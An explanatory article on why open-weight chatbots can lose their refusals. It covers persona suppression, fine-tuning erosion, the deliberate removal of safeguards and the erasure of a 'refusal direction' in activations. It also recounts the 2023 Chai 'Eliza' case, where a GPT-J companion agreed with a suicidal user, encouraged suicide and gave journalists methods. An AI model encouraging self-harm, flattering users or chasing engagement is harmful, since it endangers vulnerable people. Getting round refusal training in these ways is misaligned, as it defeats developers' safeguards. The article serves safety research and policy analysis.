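# How open-weight chatbots lose their refusals, and why a fine-tuned persona can still describe self-harm methods

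## Open weights, refusal training and personas

A chatbot sends what a person types to a language model and displays the model's reply. The model is a very large collection of numbers, called weights or parameters, that determine which words it produces. Some developers keep the weights on their own servers and sell access to the model. Others publish the weights, creating an open-weight model that anyone can download, run and alter.

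Developers usually train chatbots, including open-weight ones, to refuse requests for methods of suicide or self-harm. Some models never received this training. In others, a fictional persona overrides it, later training erodes it, or someone removes it. The model can still retain the information it was supposed to withhold. The Eliza chatbot that journalists tested in 2023 is an early example.

### How a model learns to decline

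During pre-training, the developer feeds the model an enormous body of text and adjusts its weights so that it better predicts each token (a word or a piece of one) from the tokens before it. The resulting pre-trained model continues a question as a web page might, with an answer, five more questions, or a rude reply. *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) argues that predicting so much human writing teaches a model to simulate many different characters, and that later training draws out and refines one of them, the Assistant. In Anthropic's account of the persona selection model, a chat is a kind of script in which the user's request fills the "User" turn and the language model writes what the "Assistant" would say next.

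A pre-trained model becomes an assistant through fine-tuning, which is further training on a much smaller set of examples. Developers usually start with example answers. *OLMo-Detect* (2026) describes this stage as training on pairs of prompts and responses, with the same prediction objective as in pre-training. A model that has learned to follow instructions this way is called an instruct model.

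Take a harmless case. A student asks the model to write a sick note and sign it in a doctor's name. The developer wants the model to reply that it can't sign for a doctor but can help draft a message to the school. Treat that reply as a single unit, and suppose that the pre-trained model gives it a probability *p* of 0.02. Training penalises the model by

loss = −ln *p*(example answer | request),

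which here comes to about 3.9. Each training step moves the weights slightly in the direction that lowers this number. Once *p* has risen to 0.9 the loss is about 0.1, and this example has little left to teach. (The probabilities are invented, and a real model computes them token by token.) Over thousands of such examples the habit spreads to requests that nobody wrote down in advance.

Preference training adds a comparison between two replies to the same request. The developer marks the polite refusal as chosen and the forged note as rejected, and training raises the probability of the chosen reply relative to the other. In an older method, reinforcement learning from human feedback, people rate the model's outputs and the model is trained towards replies that earn high ratings. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2025) note in *International AI Safety Report* that human feedback can be inconsistent,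 systematically flawed or incomplete. In what follows, refusal training means using either example answers or preferences to train a model to decline harmful requests.

This training makes the forged note an unlikely reply to that request, but the model keeps the ability to write it. Researchers can locate part of the difference between refused and answered requests in the model's activations, the lists of numbers it computes at each layer as it processes text. The activations for the two kinds of request separate along what researchers call a refusal direction.

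Refusals also take up a small part of the training. *Olmo 3* (2025), the technical report on a model family with a public training recipe, describes training that starts with pre-training, continues with example answers and preference tuning, and ends with reinforcement learning. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026), which reuses the recipe, puts the example-answer stage at 2.1 million examples and the preference stage at 150,000 pairs. One safety dataset contributes 10,957 of the examples (about 0.5%) and 2,203 of the pairs (about 1.5%). By comparison, one general chat dataset supplies 302,406 of the examples.

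### What a download contains

Someone who downloads an open-weight model gets its weights and can run it on their own computer or a rented one. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) stresses that the developer cannot take the weights back.

A commercial chatbot is more than its weights. Bengio and colleagues sort technical safeguards by when developers apply them: in training, when the model goes into a product, and after release, through monitoring. Refusal training changes the weights, so it is included whenever they are released. Filters are separate programs that inspect what the user writes or what the model answers, and they need not be released with the model. Even when a developer does publish one, *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) points out that anyone running the model can trivially disable the filter.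 In a survey of company practice in early 2026, *AI and Suicide Prevention* (Saltz and Leibowicz, 2026) records that Anthropic's Claude runs a classifier for suicide and self-harm that brings up a crisis banner, whereas Meta's Llama models come with protections for the developers who build on them to enable, "or not".

Developers also lose the ability to monitor how a model is used once people run their own copies. A company that serves a model from its own machines can watch for misuse, check who its customers are and close accounts. Someone running a downloaded copy needs no account, and *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) finds no central point from which the developer could observe use. Developers can embed watermarks or fingerprints that help to trace a model's descendants, but these are harder to sustain once the weights are public. Licence terms are even weaker,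 and *Beyond the Binary* (2026) cites the alleged military use of Meta's models, which Meta's licence prohibited, as evidence that legal conditions protect little in practice.

Mistakes in open-weight models are harder to correct after release. Casper and colleagues compare two OpenAI releases. After an update to GPT-4o in April 2025, outside evaluators found that the model flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm, and OpenAI restored the previous version. OpenAI could not do the same with gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model with more than three million downloads a month. It could publish a better version, but copies already downloaded would keep working unchanged.

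### Where a persona comes from

A persona is the character a model speaks as. Marks and colleagues consider even the ordinary helpful assistant a persona, so in their view a companion chatbot replaces one character with another.

The simplest way to give a model a persona is a system prompt, text that the operator places before the conversation to tell the model how to behave. It might describe a cheerful starship pilot who never breaks character. The prompt doesn't change the model's weights, so the persona disappears when the operator deletes the text.

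Fine-tuning builds the persona into the model's weights. The operator collects dialogue in the pilot's voice and trains the model on it, which makes pilot-like replies more probable, just as earlier training did for the polite refusal above. The model then replies as the pilot without a system prompt, and it also keeps any other changes the new training made.

A persona can also emerge without anyone assigning it. The model predicts each reply from the conversation so far, so a long exchange that has grown romantic or despairing makes another romantic or despairing reply more likely. Movement away from the default assistant during a conversation is called persona drift. Researchers measure it along the Assistant Axis, a direction in activation space. In the three models examined in Anthropic's *assistant axis*, this direction runs from roles such as consultant and analyst to roles such as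 ghost and hermit.

One product can have a fine-tuned character, a system prompt that adds a backstory, and a user who has talked to the character every night for months.

### Four situations that look alike

The complaint that a chatbot described a method of self-harm fits several different histories.

The model may never have been trained to refuse. Developers often publish a pre-trained model alongside the instruct model made from it. *Represented but misread* (2026) compared such pairs from four developers, some of whom had also released checkpoints from each stage of training. One branch of OLMo 3 goes straight from the pre-trained model to reinforcement learning, without first training on example answers. A company that builds a companion on a pre-trained model starts with a model that has had no refusal training. Such a model may still decline occasionally, because people decline things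 in the text it learned from.

The model may also still have its refusals, but the text in its context suppresses them. A jailbreak is an input that gets a model to answer a request it was trained to refuse. The word suggests intent, but a persona or a long emotional conversation can have the same effect unintentionally. Saltz and Leibowicz report OpenAI's finding that its safeguards degrade over many turns. Because this kind of suppression doesn't change the weights, the refusals should return in a new conversation without the persona.

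Fine-tuning changes a model's weights and can weaken its refusals by accident. A developer may fine-tune an instruct model for an ordinary purpose, using no harmful data, and end up with a model that refuses less often. *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety* (Qi, Zeng and colleagues, 2023) showed early on that harmless training data can have this effect, though to a lesser extent than data chosen to cause harm.

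Finally, someone may have removed the refusals on purpose. Casper and colleagues report thousands of open-weight text models fine-tuned specifically to disable safeguards.

It can be hard to tell from the outside which of these has happened. Clearing the system prompt and starting again shows whether the refusals were only suppressed. Comparing the model with its parent model shows whether the parent refused in the first place. Telling accident from intent is harder because the weights don't show what anyone intended, so the evidence has to come from the training data or the uploader's description of the model. A better system prompt may help with suppressed refusals, but it is a poor substitute for refusals that are no longer in the weights.

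The refusal rate is the share of harmful test requests that a model declines. The harmful-answer rate is the share that receive usable harmful content. The two don't necessarily add up to 100%, because a model can neither refuse nor help. For example, a pre-trained model may respond to a dangerous question with unrelated forum chatter. A model can also apologize and then supply the harmful content anyway, which a test that only counts apologies would score as a refusal. Rates measured on a published instruct model are weak evidence about a companion app built on a fine-tuned copy of it.

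### Declining and responding well

Answering a request for a self-harm method is dangerous, but the request may also be the clearest warning sign a person gives. A refusal alone withholds the method without responding to that warning sign.

The National Institute of Mental Health's *5 Action Steps to Help Someone Having Thoughts of Suicide* (2024) advises bystanders to ask directly about suicide, listen without judgement, help keep the person safe by reducing access to lethal means, connect them with support (in the United States, by calling or texting the 988 Lifeline) and follow up afterwards. According to the studies it draws on, asking does not increase suicidal thoughts. The World Health Organization's recommendations for non-specialist health settings, in *Mental Health, Brain Health and Substance Use*, similarly include safety planning, removing means, regular contact, problem solving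 and social support. Both aim to keep people away from the means of harm, and a chatbot that describes a method works directly against that. Withholding the information is therefore right, but it is only a small part of the support that both recommend.

Showing a crisis number and then ending the chat may also be inadequate support by clinical standards. Saltz and Leibowicz describe a safety plan as a written document that the person and a helper work out together, with warning signs, coping strategies, people to contact and steps to restrict access to means. A crisis number alone is not a safety plan. Saltz and Leibowicz also describe the "warm handoff", in which a provider personally connects someone to the next level of care. To their knowledge, no major AI company did this for self-harm in early 2026, and a model running on someone's laptop has no provider to make the connection.

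In *Independent Clinical Evaluation of General-Purpose LLM Responses to Signals of Suicide Risk*, Judd, Vaz and colleagues (2025) measured how well replies from OLMo-2-32b met clinical standards. They chose this model partly because its training data and code are public. By their standards, a good reply names the risk explicitly, shows empathy, encourages the person to reach out to others, gives a specific resource and invites them to keep talking. Forty-three therapists and trainees played fictional clients, disclosing one further risk factor in each of seven messages, and rated every reply. Across 829 replies, the model nearly always expressed empathy and encouraged the client to seek help in general terms, but it gave a specific resource in only 41% of replies and invited further conversation in 14%. Invitations became less likely as clients disclosed more risk factors, and by the seventh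 message they were about one-sixth as likely as at the start. The study covered only one model and five sequences of disclosures, and its ratings measure agreement with clinical guidelines rather than what happens to people who receive such replies.

It is less certain whether withdrawal does harm. Ni and Yang (2025), in *Even GPT Can Reject Me*, argue that an abrupt refusal can feel like rejection to someone already in distress, and propose that a chatbot explain its limits and move in stages towards other help. This is a hypothesis, and they give no data on outcomes. Kaveladze, Ghosh and colleagues (2026), in *From Risk Avoidance to User Empowerment in AI Mental Health Crisis Support*, go further and call it unacceptable to design chatbots around avoidance, which they attribute largely to companies' fear of liability. They would model chatbots on trained community helpers such as teachers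 and religious leaders, who ask about risk, stay engaged and help find a next step the person can take. Several of them worked for Microsoft, and they also suggest legal protection for developers who follow agreed guidelines, so they aren't disinterested. Their argument fits the advice to bystanders, but that advice rests on research with human helpers, and it is unclear how far it applies to software.

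Personas make this harder. Kaveladze and colleagues imagine a young person whose chatbot has spent months in character as a zany alien friend. A sudden switch to a sober crisis helper may be jarring, but attempting a crisis intervention as the alien could be just as inappropriate. They leave the problem to be worked out with users, clinicians and people who have been through such crises.

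## The Eliza chatbot of 2023 and what journalists' tests found

Eliza ran on GPT-J, an open-weight model that had never been trained to refuse requests. Early coverage obscured this. The Brussels Times' *Belgian man dies by suicide following exchanges with ChatGPT* (2023) names ChatGPT in its headline, although the article correctly identifies the model as GPT-J, which has a very different training history.

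### From GPT-J to Eliza

GPT-J dates from May 2021 and has about six billion parameters. EleutherAI's model card, *GPT-J 6B*, describes pre-training on 402 billion tokens and no further training, so GPT-J had no refusal training. EleutherAI warns that the model will not respond as ChatGPT does, because OpenAI fine-tuned ChatGPT with methods such as human feedback. It also warns against letting people interact with GPT-J without fine-tuning, supervision or moderation, and recommends that a person check or filter its output.

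Chai Research, a small company in Palo Alto, used GPT-J for a companion app. Users could talk to characters such as a "possessive girlfriend" or write their own, giving each one an opening message, facts to remember and a prompt. According to Vice's *He Would Still Be Here* (2023), the default character was called Eliza, and a search for the name also brought up several Elizas made by users. The characters differed in their prompts, but the same fine-tuned model wrote their replies.

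Irvine, Boubert and colleagues (2023), in *Rewarding Chatbots for Real-World Engagement with Millions of Users*, explain how Chai made that model more entertaining. They first fine-tuned GPT-J on novels and other literature, having found that ordinary conversational data made it bland. They then trained a second, smaller model to score replies, using the behaviour of Chai's users as the label. In one version a reply counted as good if the user sent at least two more messages after it and did not ask for a different reply. During a chat, GPT-J drafted four replies and the app displayed the one with the highest score:

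reply shown = the draft *r* with the largest *R*(*r*), where *R*(*r*) estimates the probability that *r* is engaging.

Suppose someone writes that they feel hopeless, and the app scores two draft replies (the scores here are invented). One suggests phoning a friend and scores 0.55, while the other declares undying love and scores 0.80. The app shows the declaration of love, because people tend to answer such messages. The score doesn't measure whether the reply is good for the person reading it. Chai judged the method by user retention, which rose by about 30% in a thirty-day trial when the app selected replies on both signals.

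Chai's founders told Vice they had used reinforcement learning from human feedback, a method other developers use to teach refusals. The procedure that Irvine and colleagues describe only chooses among the chatbot's drafts, without changing its weights. Whichever method the company used, the feedback in the paper was based on whether people kept chatting, and a model can't learn to decline dangerous requests from that.

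Chai did do some safety training. *Safer Conversational AI as a Source of User Delight*, a company paper from April 2023 (Lu, Korshuk and colleagues), compared five versions of the chatbot on live users. For the safest version, Chai trained on replies that users had rewritten, after discarding any that an automatic filter flagged. This version's average safety score was 70.2%, against 50.5% for the version fine-tuned only on novels. But the filter categories listed in the paper are hate, sexual content and violence, with subdivisions of each, and do not include self-harm. Filtering also removes bad examples without teaching the model how to decline, so a model could complete this training without seeing an assistant refuse a request for a self-harm method.

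The scoring was just as poorly suited to the problem, because Lu and colleagues measured safety with a separate classifier for toxic language, and a calm, friendly answer to a request for a self-harm method could plausibly pass it. They also found that blocking unsafe replies increased retention from 27.6% to 34.5% above the baseline, so a basic safety layer need not have driven away Chai's users.

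GPT-J had no trained refusals for Chai's fine-tuning to erode or for the Eliza persona to suppress. It had learned about suicide from its training text, as any model trained on a broad sample of human writing does, and the fine-tuning gave it a warm, attached voice. Thomas Rialan, one of Chai's founders, told Vice that blaming EleutherAI's model would be inaccurate, since Chai had done all the work of making it "more emotional, fun and engaging". That is a fair account of who was responsible for the product, but the technical effects of GPT-J and the fine-tuning are harder to separate. Without harmful-answer rates for GPT-J before and after Chai's fine-tuning, nobody can say whether the fine-tuning made such answers more common or only made their tone more intimate.

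### The death of a Belgian user

The case became public on 28 March 2023. La Libre's *Without these conversations with the chatbot Eliza* (2023) draws on a two-hour interview with the man's widow and her parents, and on conversations saved on his computer and phone. The newspaper called the couple Pierre and Claire to protect their two young children.

Pierre was in his thirties and worked as a health researcher. About two years before his death, he became intensely anxious about climate change. He set aside his doctorate, withdrew from his family, became very religious and came to believe that only technology could avert disaster. A year before he died, Claire was so worried that she urged him to go to an emergency department. The psychiatrist on duty there saw no reason to admit or treat him. He talked to Eliza for the last six weeks of his life, morning and evening by Claire's account.

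La Libre found that the Eliza chatbot almost always agreed with the user and never contradicted him. It told him that his wife and children were dead, and claimed a lasting attachment to him. When he raised the idea of sacrificing himself if Eliza would save the planet, the conversation continued. Belga's *We will live as one in heaven*, a news agency summary, adds that the chatbot did not try to dissuade him when he shared suicidal thoughts.

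In *Launching chatbots without having first tested the effects is not normal*, Lovens (2023) interviewed Mieke De Ketelaere, an AI specialist who had put the family in touch with La Libre. The exclamation marks and colloquial outbursts in these replies made her suspect that someone was inserting human dialogue into the chatbot to amuse themselves at Pierre's expense. Users could shape a character with their own text, but the simpler explanation is that a model fine-tuned on novels and selected for engaging replies would produce such outbursts without anyone intervening. De Ketelaere also noted that the exchange continued after the word suicide came up, when she thought the chatbot should have stopped or warned Pierre.

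Claire told La Libre she was convinced that her husband would still be alive without Eliza, and a psychiatrist he had seen from time to time felt the same. Their view deserves weight because they knew him, but the logs can't confirm what would have happened without the chatbot. The logs do support the claim that it went along with the thinking of a man who was already isolated and in distress, when he needed it to challenge him. How much that contributed to his death, alongside everything else in his life, is unknown.

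It is also unclear whether the chatbot described methods to him. The excerpts La Libre printed contain agreement and encouragement but no instructions. Pierre Dewitte, a researcher at KU Leuven, told Le Soir that the chat history included "concrete exchanges on the nature and modalities of suicide", as quoted by Vice, but this is a second-hand description. The evidence that Chai's chatbots would supply methods comes mainly from journalists who tried the app.

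### What the journalists tried

De Standaard's *Chatbot encourages Belgian to commit suicide* (2023) reports a test done before Chai added any warning. Chai said it added one on Monday 27 March; the newspaper had sent Rialan a screenshot of the result by the end of the previous week. The reporters created a character named Shirley and wrote to her as a depressed person. Shirley tried a few times to cheer them up, then moments later encouraged suicide. The app showed no alarm in that conversation or in earlier ones about suicide, and it did not suggest contacting a support service. It did have a filter for sexually explicit content, which users could switch off.

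De Standaard's published exchange shows encouragement, while reporters at Motherboard, Vice's technology section, obtained several suicide methods from the app "with very little prompting". William Beauchamp, Chai's other founder, then told them that the company had worked around the clock on a crisis feature and sent a picture of it in use. Vice reports that the platform still shared methods when a tester explicitly asked for help to die.

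Those two findings make a weak before-and-after comparison. The article dates neither, and both descriptions could refer to the same session. If the sessions were separate, the requests also seem to have differed, with little prompting in the first and an explicit request in the second. The result shows that harmful answers were still possible after the announcement, but not whether they had become rarer.

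Insider tried the app on 4 April 2023 and saw warnings on about one in three of its prompts about suicide. This fraction measures how often the app noticed the subject. It could come from three prompts or three hundred, and would be far less certain if it came from three.

None of these tests came with a published protocol specifying the requests, the number of attempts, the settings, or what counted as a harmful answer. The tests therefore cannot show how often the chatbot gave harmful answers, and a persistent tester can find even a rare failure. The reporters could also hardly have known that Chai was experimenting by assigning new users to different versions of the model. Two journalists who installed the app in the same week may have been talking to different versions.

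These tests were informal, but one genuine conversation is enough to show that a public product *can* encourage suicide or describe methods to someone who presents as distressed. Two newsrooms working separately each found a serious failure. GPT-J's training history makes both results unsurprising.

### A message underneath the reply

Beauchamp told Vice that when anyone discussed something potentially unsafe, the app would now show helpful text "underneath it", as Twitter and Instagram do. In the picture he sent, a user asks a character called Emiko for her opinion of suicide. Emiko answers that it's "pretty bad if you ask me", and a hotline appears with her answer.

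If the feature worked as he described, it involved two processes that hardly touch. One checks the conversation for signs of suicide and decides whether to display the hotline. The other is the language model, which computes its reply from the same weights and the same conversation as before:

- before the change, the user sees the model's reply;
- after it, the user sees the model's reply, plus a hotline if the check is triggered.

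The chatbot's reply is the same whether or not the check catches the prompt. Even if the check had caught every prompt that Insider typed, a person asking for a method could still have received one with a phone number below it. To change the reply itself, Chai would have had to retrain the model, or block the reply and replace it. The company already knew how to block and replace replies, since Lu and colleagues tested a version that rejected unsafe ones.

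The hotline may still have been worth adding, because someone who would never have looked for a number might use one that appears on the screen. But it can't make up for a description of a method in the same reply.

### What Chai has changed since

In June 2023 Chai published a fuller account of its safeguards, *The Chai Platform's AI Safety Framework* (Lu, Korshuk and colleagues, 2023). According to the paper, Chai screens each new character by feeding it thousands of logged conversations, sampling its replies and running a safety classifier over them. It discards the character if too much looks unsafe. The company also logs all conversations so that staff can trace a reply that a user reports. The screening is sensible because it tests a persona in the middle of realistic conversations. How well it guards against harmful replies about self-harm depends on whether the logged conversations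 include people in distress and whether the classifier recognises a bad reply to them, and the paper gives no results on either. The base model was still GPT-J fine-tuned on novels.

The paper's evidence of progress is a daily count of words:

score = (words on a list of unsafe terms) ÷ (all words in that day's conversations).

The list covers self-harm as well as hate, sex and violence, and the score fell after major updates in June 2022, October 2022 and March 2023. Lu and colleagues conclude that the model is safe to deploy, but the measure can't support that conclusion. Chai had about two million conversations a day, averaging 500 words each, or a billion words. If a thousand of those conversations each contained a harmful answer with five listed words, they would add 5,000 words, or 0.0005% of the day's total, too little to notice on a chart. A caring reply that uses the word "suicide"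 and gives a crisis number would probably make the score worse.

Chai's more recent statements address self-harm directly. *Urgent Help and Support Services* describes a prevention protocol that includes scanning every user message in real time. In a press release, Chai (2026) claims to follow guidelines from the International Association for Suicide Prevention and to take "all necessary safety measures" against self-harm. These are the company's own descriptions, and the press release also advertises its growth.

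Australia's online safety regulator, eSafety, has since legally compelled Chai to answer questions about user safety. On 16 October 2025, it sent notices to Chai and three other companion services, asking how they had protected users, especially children, from July to September of that year. eSafety's *Findings from transparency notices on AI companion apps*, published in March 2026, reports that most of the four services failed to refer users to appropriate support when chats turned to suicide or self-harm. At least three services therefore failed, and Chai was either one of them or the only exception, two and a half years after it announced its helpline message.

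## Why the knowledge survives when refusal fails

Developers of open-weight chatbots now usually include the refusal training that Eliza's model lacked. When refusal fails, their models can still give harmful answers without anyone teaching them new facts, because refusal training mostly changes how an answer begins. It leaves in place most of what the model learned in pre-training, including whatever the training text contained about suicide and self-harm.

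Researchers have tested this by comparing the words produced by models with and without refusal training, and by measuring and altering the models' activations.

### The first few words

Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, compared two instruct models, from the Llama 2 and Gemma families, with the pre-trained models behind them. They took 330 harmful requests and paired each with a harmful answer that another model had written. They then moved through each answer one token at a time, asking both models to predict the next token, and measured how far the two predictions differed. The measure is called the Kullback–Leibler divergence. At position *k* in the answer it is

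D(*k*) = Σ *p*_trained(*w*) × ln [*p*_trained(*w*) / *p*_pre-trained(*w*)],

where the sum runs over every token *w* that could come next, and both models have already read the request and the first *k* − 1 tokens of the answer. The divergence is zero when the two models make identical predictions.

Suppose that an answer can start in only two ways, by declining or by doing something else. The trained model gives declining a probability of 0.99 and the pre-trained model gives it 0.10, so the divergence is about 2.2. Forty tokens into a harmful answer, the trained model gives the next word a probability of 0.32 and the pre-trained model gives it 0.30. The divergence there is about 0.001. (These probabilities are invented.)

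The real models showed the same pattern. In both families, the divergence was much higher over the first few tokens than over the rest of the answer. Far into a harmful answer, the trained model predicted nearly the same words as a model without refusal training.

Those first tokens are also very uniform. The Llama model began 96.1% of its answers to the harmful requests with "I cannot" or "I apologize", and the Gemma model began 96.7% with "I am unable". To measure the effect of such phrases, Qi and colleagues gave the pre-trained models the opening words of a refusal and had them write the rest. Without those words, the pre-trained Llama model gave harmful answers to 68.6% of the requests. When its answer had to start with an apology followed by "but I cannot", the figure fell to 2.1%. For Gemma it fell from 85.4% to 1.0%. Every other refusal phrase also greatly reduced harmful answers,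 though by less, leaving up to 16.4% in Llama and 14.1% in Gemma.

The pre-trained models could finish a refusal because, in ordinary writing, people who start by declining a request rarely then comply. Refusal training can therefore work by making a few opening words very likely, since the model already tends to continue them as a refusal.

*When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment* (2026) develops this explanation mathematically. The tokens a model has just written help determine the next one, so it tends to continue an answer the way it began. This is useful in most writing, especially code, where a file should continue in the programming language it starts in. The same tendency gives refusal training a shortcut, because changing the first few tokens is enough to change the whole answer. It can also keep a harmful answer going. Qi and colleagues found that once an answer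 had begun harmfully, their trained models continued it that way more than half the time.

Ordinary training methods do little to correct this. People who write example answers rarely start helping with something dangerous and then refuse, so the training data contains few examples of changing course. When developers reward or penalise a model's own replies, nearly all its replies to harmful requests soon open with a refusal, which leaves almost no harmful openings to penalise.

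"Shallow" is a matter of degree, though. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) measured how strongly preference training suppressed the words of unsafe answers at each of the first 128 positions. Standard preference training still had some effect deep in the answer, averaging 3.3 on the paper's scale between positions 20 and 100, but a method that introduced training examples in stages averaged 9.0. In Princeton University's *Why it's so easy to jailbreak AI chatbots*, Prateek Mittal, one of Qi's co-authors, described deep alignment as necessary but not sufficient for stronger defences.

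### From a different opening to a harmful answer

If safety depends on the opening, a modest change in how often a model declines can greatly change how often it does harm. Let *d* be the probability that an answer to a harmful request opens by declining, and let *c* be the probability that an answer with any other opening goes on to supply harmful content. If answers that open by declining never turn harmful, then

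harmful-answer rate = (1 − *d*) × *c*.

Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a model opens by declining 99% of the time and otherwise always complies, so that *c* is 100%. One answer in a hundred is harmful. If something then lowers the chance of a declining opening to 75%, 25 answers in a hundred are harmful. The model still declines three requests out of four, so someone who tests it briefly might conclude that its refusals mostly work. Yet it now gives 25 times as many harmful answers, although its knowledge hasn't changed. A persona could have this effect just by making a formal apology sound out of character.

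The example assumes that *c* is 100%, which overstates the danger for some models. *Causal Localization of the Refusal Direction in Audio Language Models* (2026) examined models that accept speech, and altered their activations to make them less likely to start with a refusal. This turned 75% of the refusals into harmful answers in one model and none in another. If *c* were 40%, the same change in openings would still raise the harmful-answer rate 25-fold, from 0.4% to 10%.

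An answer that opens by declining can still be harmful. Even with the most effective opening, the pre-trained models that Qi and colleagues tested gave harmful answers to 1% or 2% of requests.

### The refusal direction

Examining a model's internals is a more direct way to test whether refusal and knowledge are separable. *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (Arditi, Obeso and colleagues, 2024) examined the internals of 13 open-weight chat models from the Qwen, Yi, Gemma and Llama families, ranging from 1.8 billion to 72 billion parameters.

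They ran each model on a set of harmful requests and a set of harmless ones and recorded its activations just after it had read each request. They then averaged the activations for each set and subtracted one average from the other:

refusal direction = (mean activation on harmful requests) − (mean activation on harmless requests).

An activation in a real model contains thousands of numbers, but this example uses two. Suppose harmful requests produce an average activation of (5, 2) and harmless requests an average of (1, 2). The difference is (4, 0). Only the first number separates the two sets, so a new request with the activation (4.5, 7) lies near the harmful end. In a real model the difference usually involves many numbers at once, so its direction doesn't line up with any single one. The calculation gives one candidate direction for each layer and position, and Arditi and colleagues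 kept the one that most controlled refusal and least affected other behaviour.

A difference between averages shows only that something in the model varies with the type of request, and that something might play no part in refusing. To test whether it causes refusal, Arditi and colleagues changed the activations while the models were running. When they erased this one direction, models that had refused nearly all of 100 harmful requests refused far fewer and produced unsafe answers. When they added the direction while the models read 100 harmless requests, the models started refusing them. One Gemma model, asked for the physical benefits of yoga, replied that it couldn't provide them because yoga might be dangerous.

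The first result is the best evidence in these studies that the knowledge survives. Erasing a direction removes something from the activations without adding facts, so the information in the harmful answers must have come from what the model had already learned. The model therefore had that information while it was refusing. The yoga reply shows the reverse, with the model declining to give information about yoga that it evidently still had.

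*Which Words a Model Fears* (2026) later tested the causal claim with stronger controls. It added or removed varying amounts of the refusal direction in eight models, and refusals rose and fell with the amount. Removing some of the direction cancelled 41% to 92% of the extra refusals caused by an inserted piece of text. Random directions of the same size changed the refusal rate by at most two percentage points. The original result is therefore unlikely to have come from disturbing the activations too much for the model to behave normally.

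Arditi and colleagues named the direction for what it does, but what it represents is much less clear. They acknowledge that it might stand for harm, danger or something with no simple description. The models usually refused the harmful requests, so subtracting the averages cannot separate a signal for danger from a signal for refusal. If one signal served both purposes, erasing it would make the model treat a dangerous request as safe. If there were two, the model could still mark the request as dangerous while answering it.

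### Recognising harm without refusing

In *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025) tried to distinguish these possibilities in two Llama models and one Qwen model. Models usually refuse harmful requests and answer harmless ones, so they focused on harmful requests that a model had accepted and harmless requests that it had refused.

They looked at two moments. The first was the end of the user's request. The second came slightly later, after the model had read the formatting that marks the end of the user's turn, when it was about to reply. At each moment they found the average activation for typical harmful requests and for typical harmless ones, then gave every other request a score:

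score = (similarity to the harmful average) − (similarity to the harmless average).

Similarity here means cosine similarity, which is 1 when two activations point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. If a request's similarity is 0.6 to the harmful average and 0.4 to the harmless average (invented figures), its score is +0.2, so it counts as closer to the harmful group.

At the end of the request, activations for accepted harmful requests grouped with those for other harmful requests, and activations for wrongly refused harmless requests grouped with those for other harmless ones. Just before the reply, activations grouped instead by whether the model was going to refuse, so the accepted harmful requests now sat with other requests it was going to answer.

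Zhao and colleagues also tested whether these patterns affected the models' behaviour. They calculated one direction for harmfulness, from the end of the request, and another for refusal, from the moment before the reply. The two had a cosine similarity of only about 0.1 in one of the Llama models. Adding either direction could make a model refuse a harmless request, so they needed a task in which the two would have opposite effects. After each request, they asked the model whether the request could cause harm, and it had to answer "Certainly" or "No". For a harmless request, such as how to kill the lights in a room, the right answer is "No".

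Adding the harmfulness direction switched answers from "No" to "Certainly", as though the request had become dangerous. Adding the refusal direction generally left the "No" in place, which makes sense if that direction promotes declining, because "No" is itself a kind of refusal. If harmfulness and refusal were the same thing inside the model, adding either direction would have had the same effect.

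"Recognising harm" in this research means only that activations differ reliably between harmful and harmless requests, and that changing those activations changes whether the model judges a request harmful. It does not imply concern for the person asking. If the model still answers a dangerous question, recognising the harm does not make it any safer for someone in distress.

Models do not always recognise the harm in requests they accept. Among the harmful requests that the models accepted, Zhao and colleagues' score correctly identified 93.9% in Llama 2, but only 59.3% in Llama 3 and 54.6% in Qwen2. Some of the misses may be due to the cut-off between harmful and harmless, which was a simple default. Some jailbreaks, mainly those that used persuasion, also changed the harmfulness score.

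Models often still recognized harmful requests after they stopped refusing them. When Zhao and colleagues fine-tuned models to comply with harmful requests, the models also accepted harmful requests outside the training examples, but their harmfulness scores for those requests barely changed. *Any-Depth Alignment* (2025) found that the signal of harm in a model's activations grew clearer the further the model got into a harmful answer. This signal was hard to read from the words of the answer and became obvious only at the special tokens that normally introduce the assistant's turn.

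Detecting harm and refusing can also happen at different depths in the network. *Decided Upstream, Written Late* (2026) studied a model that works in English and several Indian languages. The model's activations for harmful and harmless requests differed most clearly in the middle layers, though only weakly even there. The change in activations that accompanied a refusal grew much larger in the late layers and was almost at right angles to the harm signal. This could explain how a model detects harm in all these languages but refuses more reliably in some than in others.

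### When the two parts form

If refusal is a separate part of the model, it may also develop at a different time. Reblitz-Richardson (2026), in *Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows*, traced this through copies of OLMo 3 saved at many stages of training. He found directions that distinguish moral from neutral text and compared them at each stage with their final form in pre-training. The cosine similarity was already 0.869 early on and reached 0.999 by the end. Training on example answers then rotated these directions by about 40 degrees, and later stages did not rotate them further. A simple classifier could tell moral from neutral content perfectly at every stage.

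The pre-trained model had only a faint counterpart to the instruct model's refusal direction. Their cosine similarity was 0.155, an angle of about 81 degrees. Unrelated directions with similar statistical properties rarely exceeded 0.07, so the resemblance was real. Erasing the refusal direction from the instruct model reduced its refusal rate on the test requests from 25% to zero, while its accuracy at judging moral scenarios went from 75% to 73%. The change in refusals looks small because the starting rate was low, but the moral judgements clearly didn't depend on refusal.

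This experiment shows how refusal can disappear without damaging moral judgement, but it is only indirect evidence that knowledge of self-harm survives too, because judging right and wrong is a different ability from recalling facts. Reblitz-Richardson also swapped parts of the activations between closely matched requests to see what affected the decision to refuse. Refusal responded mainly to a narrow signal of harm, whereas moral judgement drew on much more of the model's moral representation. His main test used only 42 pairs of requests in one model, and he could not statistically confirm the size of the gap between refusal and judgement.

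The separation was weaker in Llama 3.1, where refusal drew on broad moral content. Erasing the refusal direction reduced the accuracy of moral judgements from 75% to about 60%. Erasing random directions had almost no effect, so the drop wasn't just general damage. Reblitz-Richardson also repeated a version of the test in which adding a harmfulness direction flips a model's answers. It flipped a third of them in a Qwen model, but the apparent effect in Llama 3.1 vanished when he compared it with random directions of equal strength. Zhao and colleagues had reported the effect in older Llama models, so the two results don't directly contradict each other. Still, they are a reason not to assume that every model separates harm from refusal as neatly as Qwen appears to.

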